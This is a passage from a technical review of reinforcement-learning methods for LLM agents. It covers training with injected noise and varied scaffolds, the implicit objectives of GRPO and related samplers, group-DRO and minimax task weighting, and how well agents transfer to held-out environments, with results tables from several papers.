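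Noise lowered the model's τ²-bench score by 20.0 points before reinforcement learning, 24.9 after training without noise and 21.1 after training with it. Training with noise roughly cancelled the extra sensitivity that ordinary training had added. Scores with and without noise both rose, but the model remained about as sensitive to noise as it was before reinforcement learning.

A high clean score is also a poor guide to performance under noise. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest average of the models compared on τ²-bench without noise, 90.7%, but drops to 57.3% with noise, below GLM-4.7 at 66.0% and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 64.1%. The size of each drop is approximate because some of the clean scores come from other developers' reports. The noisy scores are means over several random draws of noise, so they don't show how the models perform under the worst draw.

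### Irrelevant text in observations

Web pages and room descriptions can also confuse an agent, even when every tool works, because they contain far more than the task requires. Liu and colleagues deliberately added irrelevant text during training. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the agent might read that the wall is blue or that a monitor shows a page from an online shop. This text appeared in about half of the rollouts and did not affect the environment's behaviour or the reward. They advise adding more until success in the training environment drops noticeably.

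They trained Llama-3.1-8B in one environment at a time and tested it in the others. The table shows success rates in the held-out environments for the version of the model that had first learned from worked examples:

| Trained in | Tested in | Before RL | Original text | Extra text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | WebShop | 38.3 | 30.5 | 30.3 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | 14.1 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| ALFWorld | SciWorld | 18.0 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
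| WebShop | ALFWorld | 21.9 | 17.0 | 25.8 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | 14.1 | 9.0 | 11.8 |
| WebShop | SciWorld | 18.0 | 13.8 | 15.5 |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | 21.9 | 20.0 | 20.8 |
| Sokoban | WebShop | 38.3 | 34.0 | 37.0 |
| Sokoban | SciWorld | 18.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |

The extra text helped in seven of the nine cases, by up to 8.8 points. Training in one environment made the model worse in the others, and the extra text mainly reduced this damage. Eight of the nine scores with extra text are still below the score before reinforcement learning.

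The results for another version of the model, without the worked examples, are more mixed. After training in ALFWorld, extra text raised success in WebShop from 15.2% to 23.8% but lowered it in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, from 14.0% to 11.2%. Extra text also lowered the Sokoban score after training in WebShop. Liu and colleagues report relative gains of 33 to 43% for this version, but their printed success rates imply 20 to 30%.

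They take the experiment as causal evidence that observations with more information preserve general ability. The experiment shows that adding text can change results elsewhere, but it can't separate the amount of information from other effects of the text, such as making it harder for the policy to memorise fixed phrases.

### Scaffolds and tool formats

According to *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report*, Kuaishou varies its coding agent's training data by having the model work on the same task in several scaffolds, including Claude Code, OpenCode, Kilo Code and SWE-agent. It also writes several prompts for each code change, ranging from an expert's detailed instructions to a vague request in everyday language.

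When a prompt leaves out something essential and nobody in the sandbox can answer questions, the model can earn a reward only by guessing. Training on such prompts might make a model better at inferring what people want, but also more likely to guess when it should ask.

In *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team varied the number of tool templates used in training. These templates determine how tool descriptions, calls and results appear in the text, and they included formats based on JSON, XML, Python and TypeScript. The team held the amount of data and the training setup constant, and the score on SWE-bench Verified rose with the number of templates. This is good evidence that variety itself helped, though the team doesn't specify whether the training was supervised or used reinforcement learning.

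The team also tested whether models could write correctly formatted tool calls in five scaffolds. These are some of the results:

| Model | Mean of five scaffolds | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 92.7 | 83.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 69.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 14.0 |

GLM-4.7 scored at least 91% in three of the scaffolds and never produced a correct call in another. Qwen3-Coder-Next has both a high mean and a high minimum, but using the correct format doesn't guarantee that a model will do the task equally well in each scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder-Next scored between 70.6% and 71.3% in three scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it scored 36.2% in a JSON version of Terminus and 25.8% in Alibaba's own Qwen Code. Part of that difference probably comes from the scaffolds, since Claude Opus 4.5 also scored 5.6 points lower in Qwen Code.

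In mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, the Qwen team found that skills learned from one scaffold's rollouts didn't transfer strongly to other scaffolds. Transfer from OpenHands to SWE-agent was poor, while transfer from SWE-agent to OpenHands was moderately successful.

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OPENFORGE RL*, built a system that can train a model in existing scaffolds without rewriting them. For everyday office tasks, they used four scaffolds: a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. Each of the 343 reinforcement-learning tasks ran in only one scaffold, so unlike in KAT-Coder-V2's training, the model didn't see the same task through different scaffolds. On ClawEval, a test of such tasks, reinforcement learning raised the share of tasks solved in all three attempts from 21.7% to 31.7%, and the share solved at least once from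 52.1% to 55.9%. The model mainly became more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes. These scores compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, so they don't separate the effect of varied scaffolds from that of further training.

### Average noise and the worst noise

Random perturbations make the training mixture broader, but the objective is still an average. If ρ is the share of noisy rollouts and νⱼ is the share of noise type j among them, the ordinary expected reward becomes

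J(π) = (1 − ρ)S₀(π) + ρ[ν₁S₁(π) + … + νₖSₖ(π)]

where S₀ is the success rate without noise and Sⱼ is the success rate under noise of type j. With half the rollouts noisy and seven types in equal shares, a policy that always fails under one type loses at most 7.1 percentage points of the total. A worst-case objective would use only the lowest of S₀ to Sₖ. (NoisyAgent's separate advantages give successes under noise more weight than this formula suggests, but they set no minimum either.)

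NoisyAgent's schedule can move training away from the worst case. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of clean rollouts, 58% with failed tool calls, 57% with incomplete results and 30% with misleading results. Failed calls and incomplete results each lower success by less than five points, so the trainer makes both more common and more severe. It leaves misleading results as they are, and their share of the noise falls. An adversary looking for the agent's worst failure would use only misleading results.

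Training against that adversary from the beginning has two problems. If it makes every rollout fail, GRPO gets no signal, and if there are no limits on what it can change, it can make the task unsolvable, like the adversary in the maze. Increasing the noise gradually is a sensible way to train because some rollouts still succeed, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum success rate under the most damaging noise in the range.

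A developer could raise the noise gradually at first, then give extra weight to the type of noise with the lowest success rate, within limits that keep the tasks solvable. To check whether this worked, the developer would need results for each type and severity of noise.

### Noise types left out of training

AgentNoiseBench and NoisyAgent both divide noise into user noise and tool noise, and they share some authors. The gains in these tests therefore show that an agent can learn to handle kinds of noise it has trained on, but not how well it would handle a kind it hasn't trained on. Testing this would mean training on six of the seven types, measuring success on the seventh, and repeating the experiment with each type left out in turn. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their types don't cover every imperfection and that real noise can combine and change over time.

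Training on one type of tool failure may not help with another, because they call for different skills. After an error message, an agent can usually try again. When a tool returns a wrong price without an error message, the agent has to compare the price with another source or notice that it is implausible. An agent trained only on error messages might become very good at retrying and still act on wrong prices.

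There is some evidence that perturbations can help beyond the conditions they imitate. NoisyAgent improved slightly on clean tasks, and the irrelevant text that Liu and colleagues added improved results in environments with different goals and tools. Less encouragingly, Yu and colleagues found that training carried over between similar scaffolds, but that the model remained weak at recovering from errors after reinforcement learning in all four. Their trainer also discarded rollouts that ended in a network failure, a crash or a timeout. This avoids penalising the model for faults it couldn't control, but also prevents it from learning from those rollouts.

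A type of noise that an agent saw in training can later occur in a different pattern. If each search fails independently 20% of the time, an agent that tries up to three times gets a result 99.2% of the time. If the search service is down for the whole rollout, retrying never helps, and the agent has to find another source or tell the customer that it can't finish. Both cases produce the same error message, and an agent that has practised only with independent failures has had no reason to learn when to stop retrying.

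## Training that gives extra weight to hard or failing tasks

A developer can change what a model practises on by adding noise or extra scaffolds, or keep the tasks the same and give more weight to the ones the model fails. Most reinforcement learning for language models already does the latter to some degree, because common algorithms weight easy and hard tasks differently even when the trainer samples them equally often.

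### The objectives implied by GRPO and rejection sampling

Davis and Recht (2025) worked out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* what several algorithms maximise when every reward is 0 or 1. Let p be the model's success rate on a task. Each algorithm maximises the average of h(p) over the tasks, where h is an increasing function that depends on how the algorithm scales its updates. For REINFORCE, h(p) = p, so it maximises the expected reward. GRPO divides its updates by the standard deviation of the rewards in the rollout group, and its h(p) is close to 2 arcsin √p. Rejection sampling trains only on the correct rollouts and averages over them, and its h(p) is close to log p.

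The slope of h is the weight that a small improvement in the success rate receives. It is 1 for expected reward, 1/√(p(1−p)) for GRPO and 1/p for the logarithm. These slopes assume a very large number of rollouts per task. Davis and Recht's formulas also give the weights for small groups:

| Algorithm | Rollouts per task | Weight at 1% success | At 50% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | Any number | 1 | 1 | 1 |
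| GRPO | Very many | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| GRPO | 8 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Rejection sampling | Very many | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | 8 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

With eight rollouts, most of the extra weight on hard tasks disappears. A task with a 1% success rate gives GRPO a signal only about 8% of the time, and a single success then has an advantage of √7, or about 2.6.

GRPO also gives a nearly solved task as much weight as a nearly hopeless one, so it doesn't optimise for the worst case. In the earlier example, families A, B and C make up 60, 30 and 10% of the mixture. Policy 1 succeeds on 95, 90 and 20% of their tasks, and policy 2 on 85, 82 and 75%. If all tasks in a family are equally hard, GRPO's function averages 2.46 for policy 1 and 2.30 for policy 2, so GRPO favours policy 1, as expected reward does. Rejection sampling uses the logarithm, which averages −0.22 for policy 1 and −0.19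 for policy 2, so it favours policy 2, which has the higher success rate on its worst family.

A high weight on a hard task doesn't always produce a large update, because success rates near 0 or 1 are usually difficult to change. Suppose a model chooses between one right and one wrong answer, and training adjusts only the log-odds of the right one. A small change in the log-odds then changes the success rate p in proportion to p(1−p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only 0.01 when p is 1%. With eight rollouts, the average update on a task solved 1% of the time is about 4% as large as on a task solved half the time under expected reward, 6% under GRPO, and 15% under rejection sampling. In this simple example, all three algorithms learn mostly from tasks of medium difficulty.

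Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain success rate. If a model is flexible enough to answer every question correctly every time, doing so is best under all of them. The choice matters more in a broad mixture of tasks, which may compete for the model's capacity or for training time.

### Sampling tasks by difficulty

A trainer can also change the weights by drawing some tasks more often than others. For Kimi k1.5, Du and colleagues recorded the model's success rate p on each problem and drew problems in proportion to the failure rate, 1 − p. If the recorded rates are up to date and the algorithm otherwise maximises expected reward, this amounts to minimising the mean of the squared failure rates. That mean is 0.069 for policy 1 and 0.029 for policy 2, so the method favours policy 2 and gives more weight to the worst case.

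It also draws impossible problems most often. Suppose the model can never solve 20% of the problems, perhaps because their reference answers are wrong, and solves the others 80% of the time. The impossible problems make up 56% of the draws, and the model learns nothing from them.

A curriculum avoids much of this waste by starting with easy tasks and moving to harder ones as the model improves. NoisyAgent's schedule increases noise in the same way. At any point in training, a curriculum favours tasks of medium difficulty for the model, near the edge of its ability. It reaches the tasks the model does worst on only if the model improves enough, so a run that ends early may never include them.

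*Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) directly favours problems with intermediate success rates. In a run of 250 steps, this sampler almost always beat uniform sampling on two benchmarks, both with one attempt per problem and with four. It also classified many problems as unsolvable and left more than 600 others unsampled, because it favoured problems that the model had already solved a few times. The average score rose while training shifted away from the problems on which the model did worst.

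*DAPO* keeps only groups of rollouts that mix successes and failures, and replaces the rest, which lets it reach the same performance in fewer steps. With eight rollouts per group, a group passes this filter 99% of the time if the model's success rate on the problem is 50%, but only 8% of the time if the rate is 1% or 99%. Bay and Yearick show that the discarded share grows as the model masters more problems, then levels off because some problems keep giving mixed results.

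*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO's filter biases training towards a narrow band of mid-difficulty problems. The filter does narrow the batch in this way, but GRPO already favoured these problems, because the groups that the filter discards would have had zero advantages anyway. Replacing them makes the average update larger without changing its direction much.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) finds that, on difficult prompts, the filter strengthens the average push away from a wrong answer much more than the average push towards a right one. At a success rate of 1% with eight rollouts, the first grows about fifteenfold, while the second hardly changes. The paper concludes that the model learns to avoid the errors it has made instead of learning the rare solution. But the advantages in each group the filter keeps still add up to zero, so the total push towards right answers equals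 the total push away from wrong ones.

*Reinforce-Ada* instead gives harder prompts more rollouts. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 8% with eight rollouts and 47% with 64. Of the sampling methods here, this one most helps the hardest tasks that the model can still solve.

### Worst-case training for robots and image classifiers

Explicit worst-case methods predate reinforcement learning for reasoning models. In 2016, Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced EPOpt, which trains a policy on many simulated robots that differ in mass, friction and other properties. In each round, the trainer runs the policy on a sample of these robots and updates it on only the worst fraction of the rollouts, such as the worst tenth, so the objective is conditional value at risk (CVaR). The resulting policies walked and hopped under a wider range of physical conditions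 than policies trained on a single simulated robot.

EPOpt depends on graded rewards, such as how far the robot travels. If a coding agent gets a reward of 0 or 1 and fails more than a tenth of its rollouts, the worst tenth, which EPOpt would train on, are all failures. Their rewards are all equal, so they would give GRPO no training signal.

Sagawa and colleagues applied group DRO to large image and text classifiers in 2019. It made little difference on its own, because the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly and differences between groups showed up only on new data. When they regularised the networks strongly or stopped training early, so that the networks could no longer fit every example, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points over training on average loss, while average accuracy stayed high.

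A year later, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, compared training that minimises average loss with specialised methods, including group DRO, on seven image datasets. They trained each model on some domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and tested it on one it hadn't seen, such as sketches. When they tuned every method with equal care, minimising average loss did about as well as any other method.

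The two results are compatible because Sagawa and colleagues measured performance on the worst group in the training data, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured accuracy in a new domain. Together they suggest that a worst-case objective can improve the worst performance among the groups it includes, but that a developer shouldn't expect it to help much elsewhere.

Reinforcement learning for language models changes the problem in two ways. Success rates on hard tasks usually stay well below 100% throughout training, so the groups remain distinguishable and their weights continue to matter. But the trainer needs a reliable measure of how badly each group is doing, and GRPO's loss is a poor one.

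### Difficulty groups in mathematics

In January 2026, Panaganti and colleagues adapted group DRO to GRPO. They separately tested Prompt-GDRO, which changes how much each prompt counts, and Rollout-GDRO, which changes how many attempts each prompt gets. They grouped math problems by difficulty, so their experiments don't test whether a worst-case objective protects performance across different environments.

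Both begin by sorting the prompts into ten bins by success rate, each covering ten percentage points. A prompt's success rate is how often at least one of eight attempts succeeds, averaged over recent visits. A prompt changes bins only if its average crosses the boundary by a set margin, which stops it from moving back and forth by chance.

Prompt-GDRO then calculates the mean loss of the prompts in each bin and smooths it over time. It multiplies the advantages of every prompt in bin b by exp(ηS_b), where S_b is the smoothed loss and η is 0.65, and caps the multiplier at 15. A bin whose loss is one unit higher gets about 1.9 times the weight. The multiplier applies to each prompt, so a bin's total influence also depends on how many prompts it holds.

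Exponential weights correspond to a softened version of the worst-group objective:

R_η = (1/η) log(e^(ηL₁) + e^(ηL₂) + … + e^(ηL_B))

Here L_b is the loss in bin b and B is the number of bins. As η grows, R_η approaches the loss of the worst bin, and it never exceeds that loss by more than log(B)/η. With ten bins and η at 0.65, this margin is about 3.5 units of loss, so the objective only loosely approximates the worst case. The looseness is useful because the bin losses are noisy estimates, and a strict worst-case rule would put all the weight on whichever bin happened to look worst.

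Rollout-GDRO weights all prompts equally and moves attempts between bins, keeping the mean at four per prompt. Panaganti and colleagues prove that the noise in the update is smallest when the number of attempts per prompt is proportional to the square root of the bin's variance. If two bins are equally common and one has nine times the variance of the other, its prompts should get six attempts and the others two. These variances are unknown, so the trainer learns which numbers of attempts work best, and applies a penalty per attempt in each bin to keep the mean at four.

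These are the shares of test problems solved at least once in eight attempts, with the relative gain over GRPO in brackets:

| Model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 50.74 | 55.68 (+9.74%) | 56.14 (+10.64%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 56.31 | 63.70 (+13.13%) | 62.27 (+10.59%) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 62.04 | 67.60 (+8.96%) | 67.75 (+9.20%) |

Prompt-GDRO gains between 4.9 and 7.4 percentage points. Both methods use the same number of rollouts as GRPO, although they add some bookkeeping at each step. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which can overstate the performance of runs whose scores fluctuate more.

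The gains are averages over problems, so they don't show that the lowest success rates rose as much. On AIME, the test with the lowest scores, Prompt-GDRO's mean success rate was only 1.5 to 1.7 points higher than GRPO's, while its mean over all six tests was 3.3 to 5.5 points higher. Panaganti and colleagues report worst-group results only for a small side experiment on MATH, a set of competition problems. The worst group's success rate there was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO.

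Prompt-GDRO also probably did not concentrate on the worst bin. The paper defines bin 0 as the prompts that the model solves least often and higher bins as easier ones, though some of its figure captions describe the reverse order. If the definition is right, the method gave more weight early in training to prompts that were easier than the typical prompt in the data. Panaganti and colleagues call these the learnable frontier. Only the largest model's weights later shifted slightly towards the harder bins. The method may therefore have worked as a curriculum, even though its formula approximates a worst-case objective.

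### Whole tasks as groups

*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses groups that are closer to environments, with each group being a kind of puzzle. It trains Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown (combining numbers to reach a target), zebra puzzles, and a text version of ARC. Its method, MT-GRPO, gives more weight to kinds of puzzle with low rewards.

They noticed that the trainer can't use GRPO's loss to identify the worst-performing task. If every rollout fails, all the advantages are zero, and the loss is about the same as when every rollout succeeds. MT-GRPO therefore uses the rewards instead. Prompt-GDRO seems to have the same problem, because Panaganti and colleagues base its bin scores on GRPO's loss plus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This might explain why its weights didn't settle on the hardest bin.

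A strict worst-case objective worked badly even with rewards as the signal. It gave nearly all the weight to the worst task, switched when another task fell behind, and gave Countdown almost no weight after the early steps. Ramesh and colleagues therefore also measured how fast each task improves. A task gains weight if its reward is low or its progress is slow, and a setting λ controls how much reward counts relative to progress.

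Even when task weights are well chosen, the model may not learn from the tasks in those proportions. Suppose 75% of ARC prompts and 20% of zebra puzzles give no signal because all their rollouts have the same result. If the trainer draws both equally often, it gets 25 useful ARC prompts for every 80 useful zebra puzzles, so ARC makes up 24% of the useful prompts instead of 50%. DAPO's filter doesn't correct this because it refills the batch with any prompts that give a signal, regardless of task. MT-GRPO keeps drawing from each task until the useful prompts match the intended shares or it reaches a limit on extra draws.

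With three tasks, MT-GRPO raised accuracy on the worst one by at least six points over every baseline, and also raised the average. A second experiment used easy, medium and hard versions of each puzzle, for nine tasks in total. With a high λ, the worst-task score was 16 points higher than GRPO's and 6 points higher than DAPO's, but the average dropped as λ increased. A low λ raised scores on the hard tasks and lowered them on the easy ones. The trade-off between policies 1 and 2 therefore also appears in actual training.

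The comparison with DAPO is fairer than the one with plain GRPO, because MT-GRPO and DAPO both generate extra rollouts to fill each batch and so use more compute per training step than plain GRPO. Ramesh and colleagues also measured training time in a third experiment, which used a 7-billion-parameter model and a mixture of mathematics, ARC and science questions. DAPO took 13.3 hours to reach its final worst-task accuracy of 25%, and MT-GRPO reached the same level in 5.5 hours.

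### Worst-source sampling and uniform sampling

Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, come closest to comparing a worst-case method with a uniform mixture at equal compute. They gave each sampling method the same number of training examples. (The regret in the title is the accumulated gap between the worst loss during training and the best attainable worst loss. It differs from the minimax regret that compares a policy with the best one in each environment.)

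At each step, their sampler picks the data source with the highest sum of recent average loss and an allowance for uncertainty, which grows while the source goes unused. Older results count for less and less because the worst source can change during training. In one run, ARC started with higher rewards than Countdown but later fell behind. The sampler switched to ARC soon afterwards, while an older method that adds up all past results continued to favour Countdown.

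The table compares this sampler with uniform sampling. It includes supervised fine-tuning and preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, as well as GRPO:

| Training and model | Lowest score, uniform | Lowest score, worst-source | Average, uniform | Average, worst-source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2 | 28.5 | 39.4 | 37.9 |
| Supervised, Llama3.1-8B | 22.1 | 24.2 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
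| Preference, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Preference, Llama3.2-3B | 73.8 | 77.4 | 81.1 | 81.9 |
| GRPO on puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9 | 21.8 | 29.0 | 28.7 |
| GRPO on commonsense questions, GLM4-9B | 77.9 | 84.9 | 84.1 | 87.7 |

The lowest score rose in all six settings, by 1.4 to 7.0 points. The average rose in three and fell in three, by 1.5 points at most. In the one setting for which Zang and colleagues give the time per step, both methods took about 21.9 seconds. This is good evidence that choosing the worst source can raise the lowest score among trained groups with little or no extra time, and without necessarily lowering the average.

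Some of the individual gains are uncertain. On the commonsense questions, each method's lowest category score is a multiple of 1/86, which suggests that the weakest category had 86 test questions. A gain of seven points would then mean six more correct answers, and each score would have a standard error of around four points. For preference training with Qwen2.5-3B, the gain over three runs was 2.6 ± 1.0 points.

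All these mixtures have two to four sources, while DeepSeek-V3.2's had 1,827 synthetic environments. Zang and colleagues prove a bound on the average gap between the worst loss and the best attainable one, which is proportional to (K/T)^(1/4) for K sources and T steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Keeping the same bound with 1,827 sources instead of 3 would take about 600 times as many steps. The proof assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have, so this figure is only a rough guide. Having so many environments is also a practical difficulty, because a sampler that uses one source per step needs 1,827 steps to visit each of them once.

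A developer with that many environments would probably group them into a few dozen families and track those. The method could then raise the worst family's average without revealing that the model always fails one of its environments. *Multi-Task GRPO* and Zang and colleagues' paper both tested models on single-answer questions and puzzles, so it is still unknown whether the gains carry over to agents that use tools over many turns.

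### The worst responses to each prompt

Some developers apply CVaR to a model's responses instead of its tasks. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it in the reinforcement-learning stage of training on human preferences, where a reward model gives each response a graded score. Training then concentrates on the lowest-scoring responses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the objective as

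max over π of E_x[CVaR_α(G(x, Y))]

where x is a prompt, Y is a response from the policy and G is its score. The formula takes the worst fraction α of responses to each prompt, then averages over prompts. It can make a model less likely to write an occasional terrible answer, but it sets no floor across tasks, because good results on most prompts can still outweigh a prompt on which every response is bad.

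With rewards of 0 and 1, this objective would even favour easy tasks. If α is 20% and the model fails a task more than 20% of the time, the worst fifth of its responses are all failures, and raising the success rate slightly doesn't change that. Only tasks with success rates above 80% would contribute to the objective. A developer who wants to protect the hardest tasks has to take the worst fraction over tasks or environments instead of over responses.

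### Tasks that never yield a success

These weights can't help with a task on which the model never succeeds, because they multiply advantages that are all zero. Davis and Recht argue that this whole family of algorithms, which trains on right and wrong answers, can't make progress if neither the starting model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

A sampler that always picks the source with the lowest reward will also keep picking one whose tasks are impossible, so the model will practice other tasks less. Minimax regret would avoid this only if the trainer knew that the tasks were impossible, but from the rewards alone, an impossible task looks the same as one that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts.

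More rollouts help when success is rare but possible. A task with a 1% success rate needs 69 rollouts for a 50% chance of at least one success, and a task with a 0.1% success rate needs 693. If an agent takes an hour per attempt, 693 rollouts may be impractical.

*Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes a trainer that samples responses in stages and stops when one is correct, which saves rollouts on easy prompts. If all the responses fail, the trainer replaces one of them with a correct response from earlier in training, so the group has both correct and incorrect responses to compare. This only works if the model has solved the task before. Otherwise, the developer has to add something new, such as expert demonstrations (as in SciWorld), an easier version of the task or a corrected verifier.

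## Results on environments the model was not trained on

Adjusting the weights during training can raise the lowest score among the groups that the trainer tracks. After release, an agent also encounters shops, games and office systems that were not in any of those groups. Tests in held-out environments measure how much of its training carries over.

### New levels of the same game

In 2019, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels. They trained agents on each game for 200 million steps, using between 100 and 100,000 levels. Agents trained on few levels scored much higher on those levels than on new ones. The gap narrowed with more training levels, and closing it took as many as 10,000.

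Every agent had the same amount of practice, so the smaller gap came from variety, not extra training. This supports the most modest claim about breadth, that more training environments raise the mean score on new ones from the same source. It doesn't bear on the stronger claims, because each agent learned a single game, the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, and the scores were averages over levels.

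Language-model agents trained with reinforcement learning do well on new tasks in a familiar environment, which are their nearest equivalent of new game levels. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on only the easier tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Its score on the harder tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

### One training environment and four new ones

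Xi and colleagues then tested what happens when the environment changes. Besides WebShop, they used SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items from the game Minecraft), the ALFWorld household, and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time and tested each of them in all five. The table shows the larger model's scores, averaged over eight attempts at each task:

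| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No environment | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The larger model gained an average of 41 points in the environment it trained in and 3.44 points in held-out environments, where the smaller model gained 3.32. These small averages combine large gains and large losses. The larger model's WebShop score rose by 18.5 points after training in SearchQA and fell by 18.3 points after training in BabyAI. Of the 40 held-out scores for the two models, 12 were lower than before training. Several of those drops are only one or two points, and the published table has no error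 margins, so some may be noise.

The average score across all five environments rose in each of the ten training runs, but the lowest of the five scores fell in six of them. After training in SearchQA, for example, the larger model's average rose by 7.7 points, while its lowest score, in ALFWorld, dropped from 26.6 to 16.8.

Transcripts help explain the best transfer, which was from SearchQA to WebShop. The untrained model typed a customer's whole request into WebShop's search bar and had trouble finding the relevant details on the results page. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the key details and chose the right product.

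The damage from BabyAI is harder to explain. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model came to depend on the list of valid actions BabyAI gives at every step, so it failed to choose valid actions in WebShop, which has no list. This can be at most part of the explanation. Adding BabyAI after TextCraft did lower the larger model's WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0, but it raised the smaller model's from 15.3 to 28.4. The larger model also improved slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which don't list valid actions either. Retraining in BabyAI with the list hidden would test the explanation directly.

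Training on other environments improved BabyAI scores in all eight cases, but ALFWorld scores in only three of eight. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action, which gives an agent unfamiliar with the environment no hint about what went wrong.

### Two environments in sequence and five in a mixture

Training in a second environment did little harm to skills learned in the first. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model in WebShop and then in TextCraft, its WebShop score fell slightly, from 86.5 to 86.3. It scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9 it reached when trained in TextCraft alone.

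The order of training strongly affected scores in the three environments that neither stage covered. A model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft and 10 points higher in ALFWorld than one trained in the reverse order. The number of environments can't explain this difference, because both models trained in the same two. Xi and colleagues attribute it to an easy-to-hard curriculum, since BabyAI gives detailed feedback and SearchQA gives little.

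Xi and colleagues also trained one model on a random mixture of all five environments, and others on the five in sequence. The final scores were similar, although long sequences led to more forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA. They conclude that training in several environments substantially improves generalisation. However, they tested the model trained on the mixture in the same five environments. That result shows one model can learn all five without much interference, but it doesn't show how well the model generalises to new environments. A held-out test would leave out each environment in turn and keep the total number of rollouts fixed.

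### Environments that preserve other skills

Llama-3.1-8B fared worse in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Without their added irrelevant text, training in one environment lowered 16 of 18 held-out scores, so the best training environment was the one that did the least damage. They looked for properties that distinguish such environments and identified two: the amount of information in each observation and the complexity of the planning. For the version of the model that had first learned from worked examples, the results were:

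| Trained in | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Mean change in held-out success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 points |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 points |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 points |

SciWorld and Sokoban both have long observations and long attempts. WebShop has long product pages but needs little planning, while ALFWorld needs more planning but describes its rooms briefly. Realism mattered less than these properties. SciWorld and ALFWorld both involve moving and combining objects in rooms, but a model trained on Sokoban's abstract box puzzles scored three points higher in SciWorld than one trained in ALFWorld.

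How much a model learns in its training environment does not seem to fully explain how much it forgets elsewhere. Training in ALFWorld raised success there by 60.6 points, while training in SciWorld raised success there by only 20.2, so the ALFWorld model might have forgotten more because it learned more. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained a model for longer in Sokoban, until its success there had risen by 68.4 points. It still kept more of its other skills than the model trained in ALFWorld.

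The measure of planning is less convincing. Failed attempts count as 50 steps, the maximum, so the average number of steps also reflects how often the model fails. The four environments rank in the same order by average steps as by the starting model's failure rate, from Sokoban (highest) to WebShop (lowest), so the effect of longer plans can't be separated from that of difficulty. Four environments are also very few for identifying two causes, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". Their experiment with irrelevant text tested the effect of richer observations more directly, but they ran no similar test for planning.

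Supervised training before reinforcement learning made a larger difference. It reduced later losses in the environments it covered but made losses worse in the one it left out. Liu and colleagues' worked examples covered WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, but not Sokoban. Reinforcement learning in Sokoban cut WebShop success by 56% in the model without these examples and by only 11% in the model with them. After reinforcement learning in WebShop, however, Sokoban success rose by 2% in the model without the examples and fell by 36% in the model with them.

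The models' earlier training may also explain part of the difference between Liu and colleagues' average losses and Xi and colleagues' average gains. Xi and colleagues started from general-purpose models that had not been trained in any of the five environments. Some of their held-out gains could come from basic agent skills, such as writing valid actions and keeping track of the goal, which Liu and colleagues' models had already been trained on. The studies also used different model families, so this explanation remains a guess.

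The best training environment also depends on the model, so environments can't be ranked by their properties alone. Of Xi and colleagues' five environments, TextCraft gave the 7-billion-parameter model its largest mean gain in held-out environments, 6.7 points, but it was the worst choice for the 3-billion-parameter model, which lost 0.7 points.

### Games with unfamiliar states

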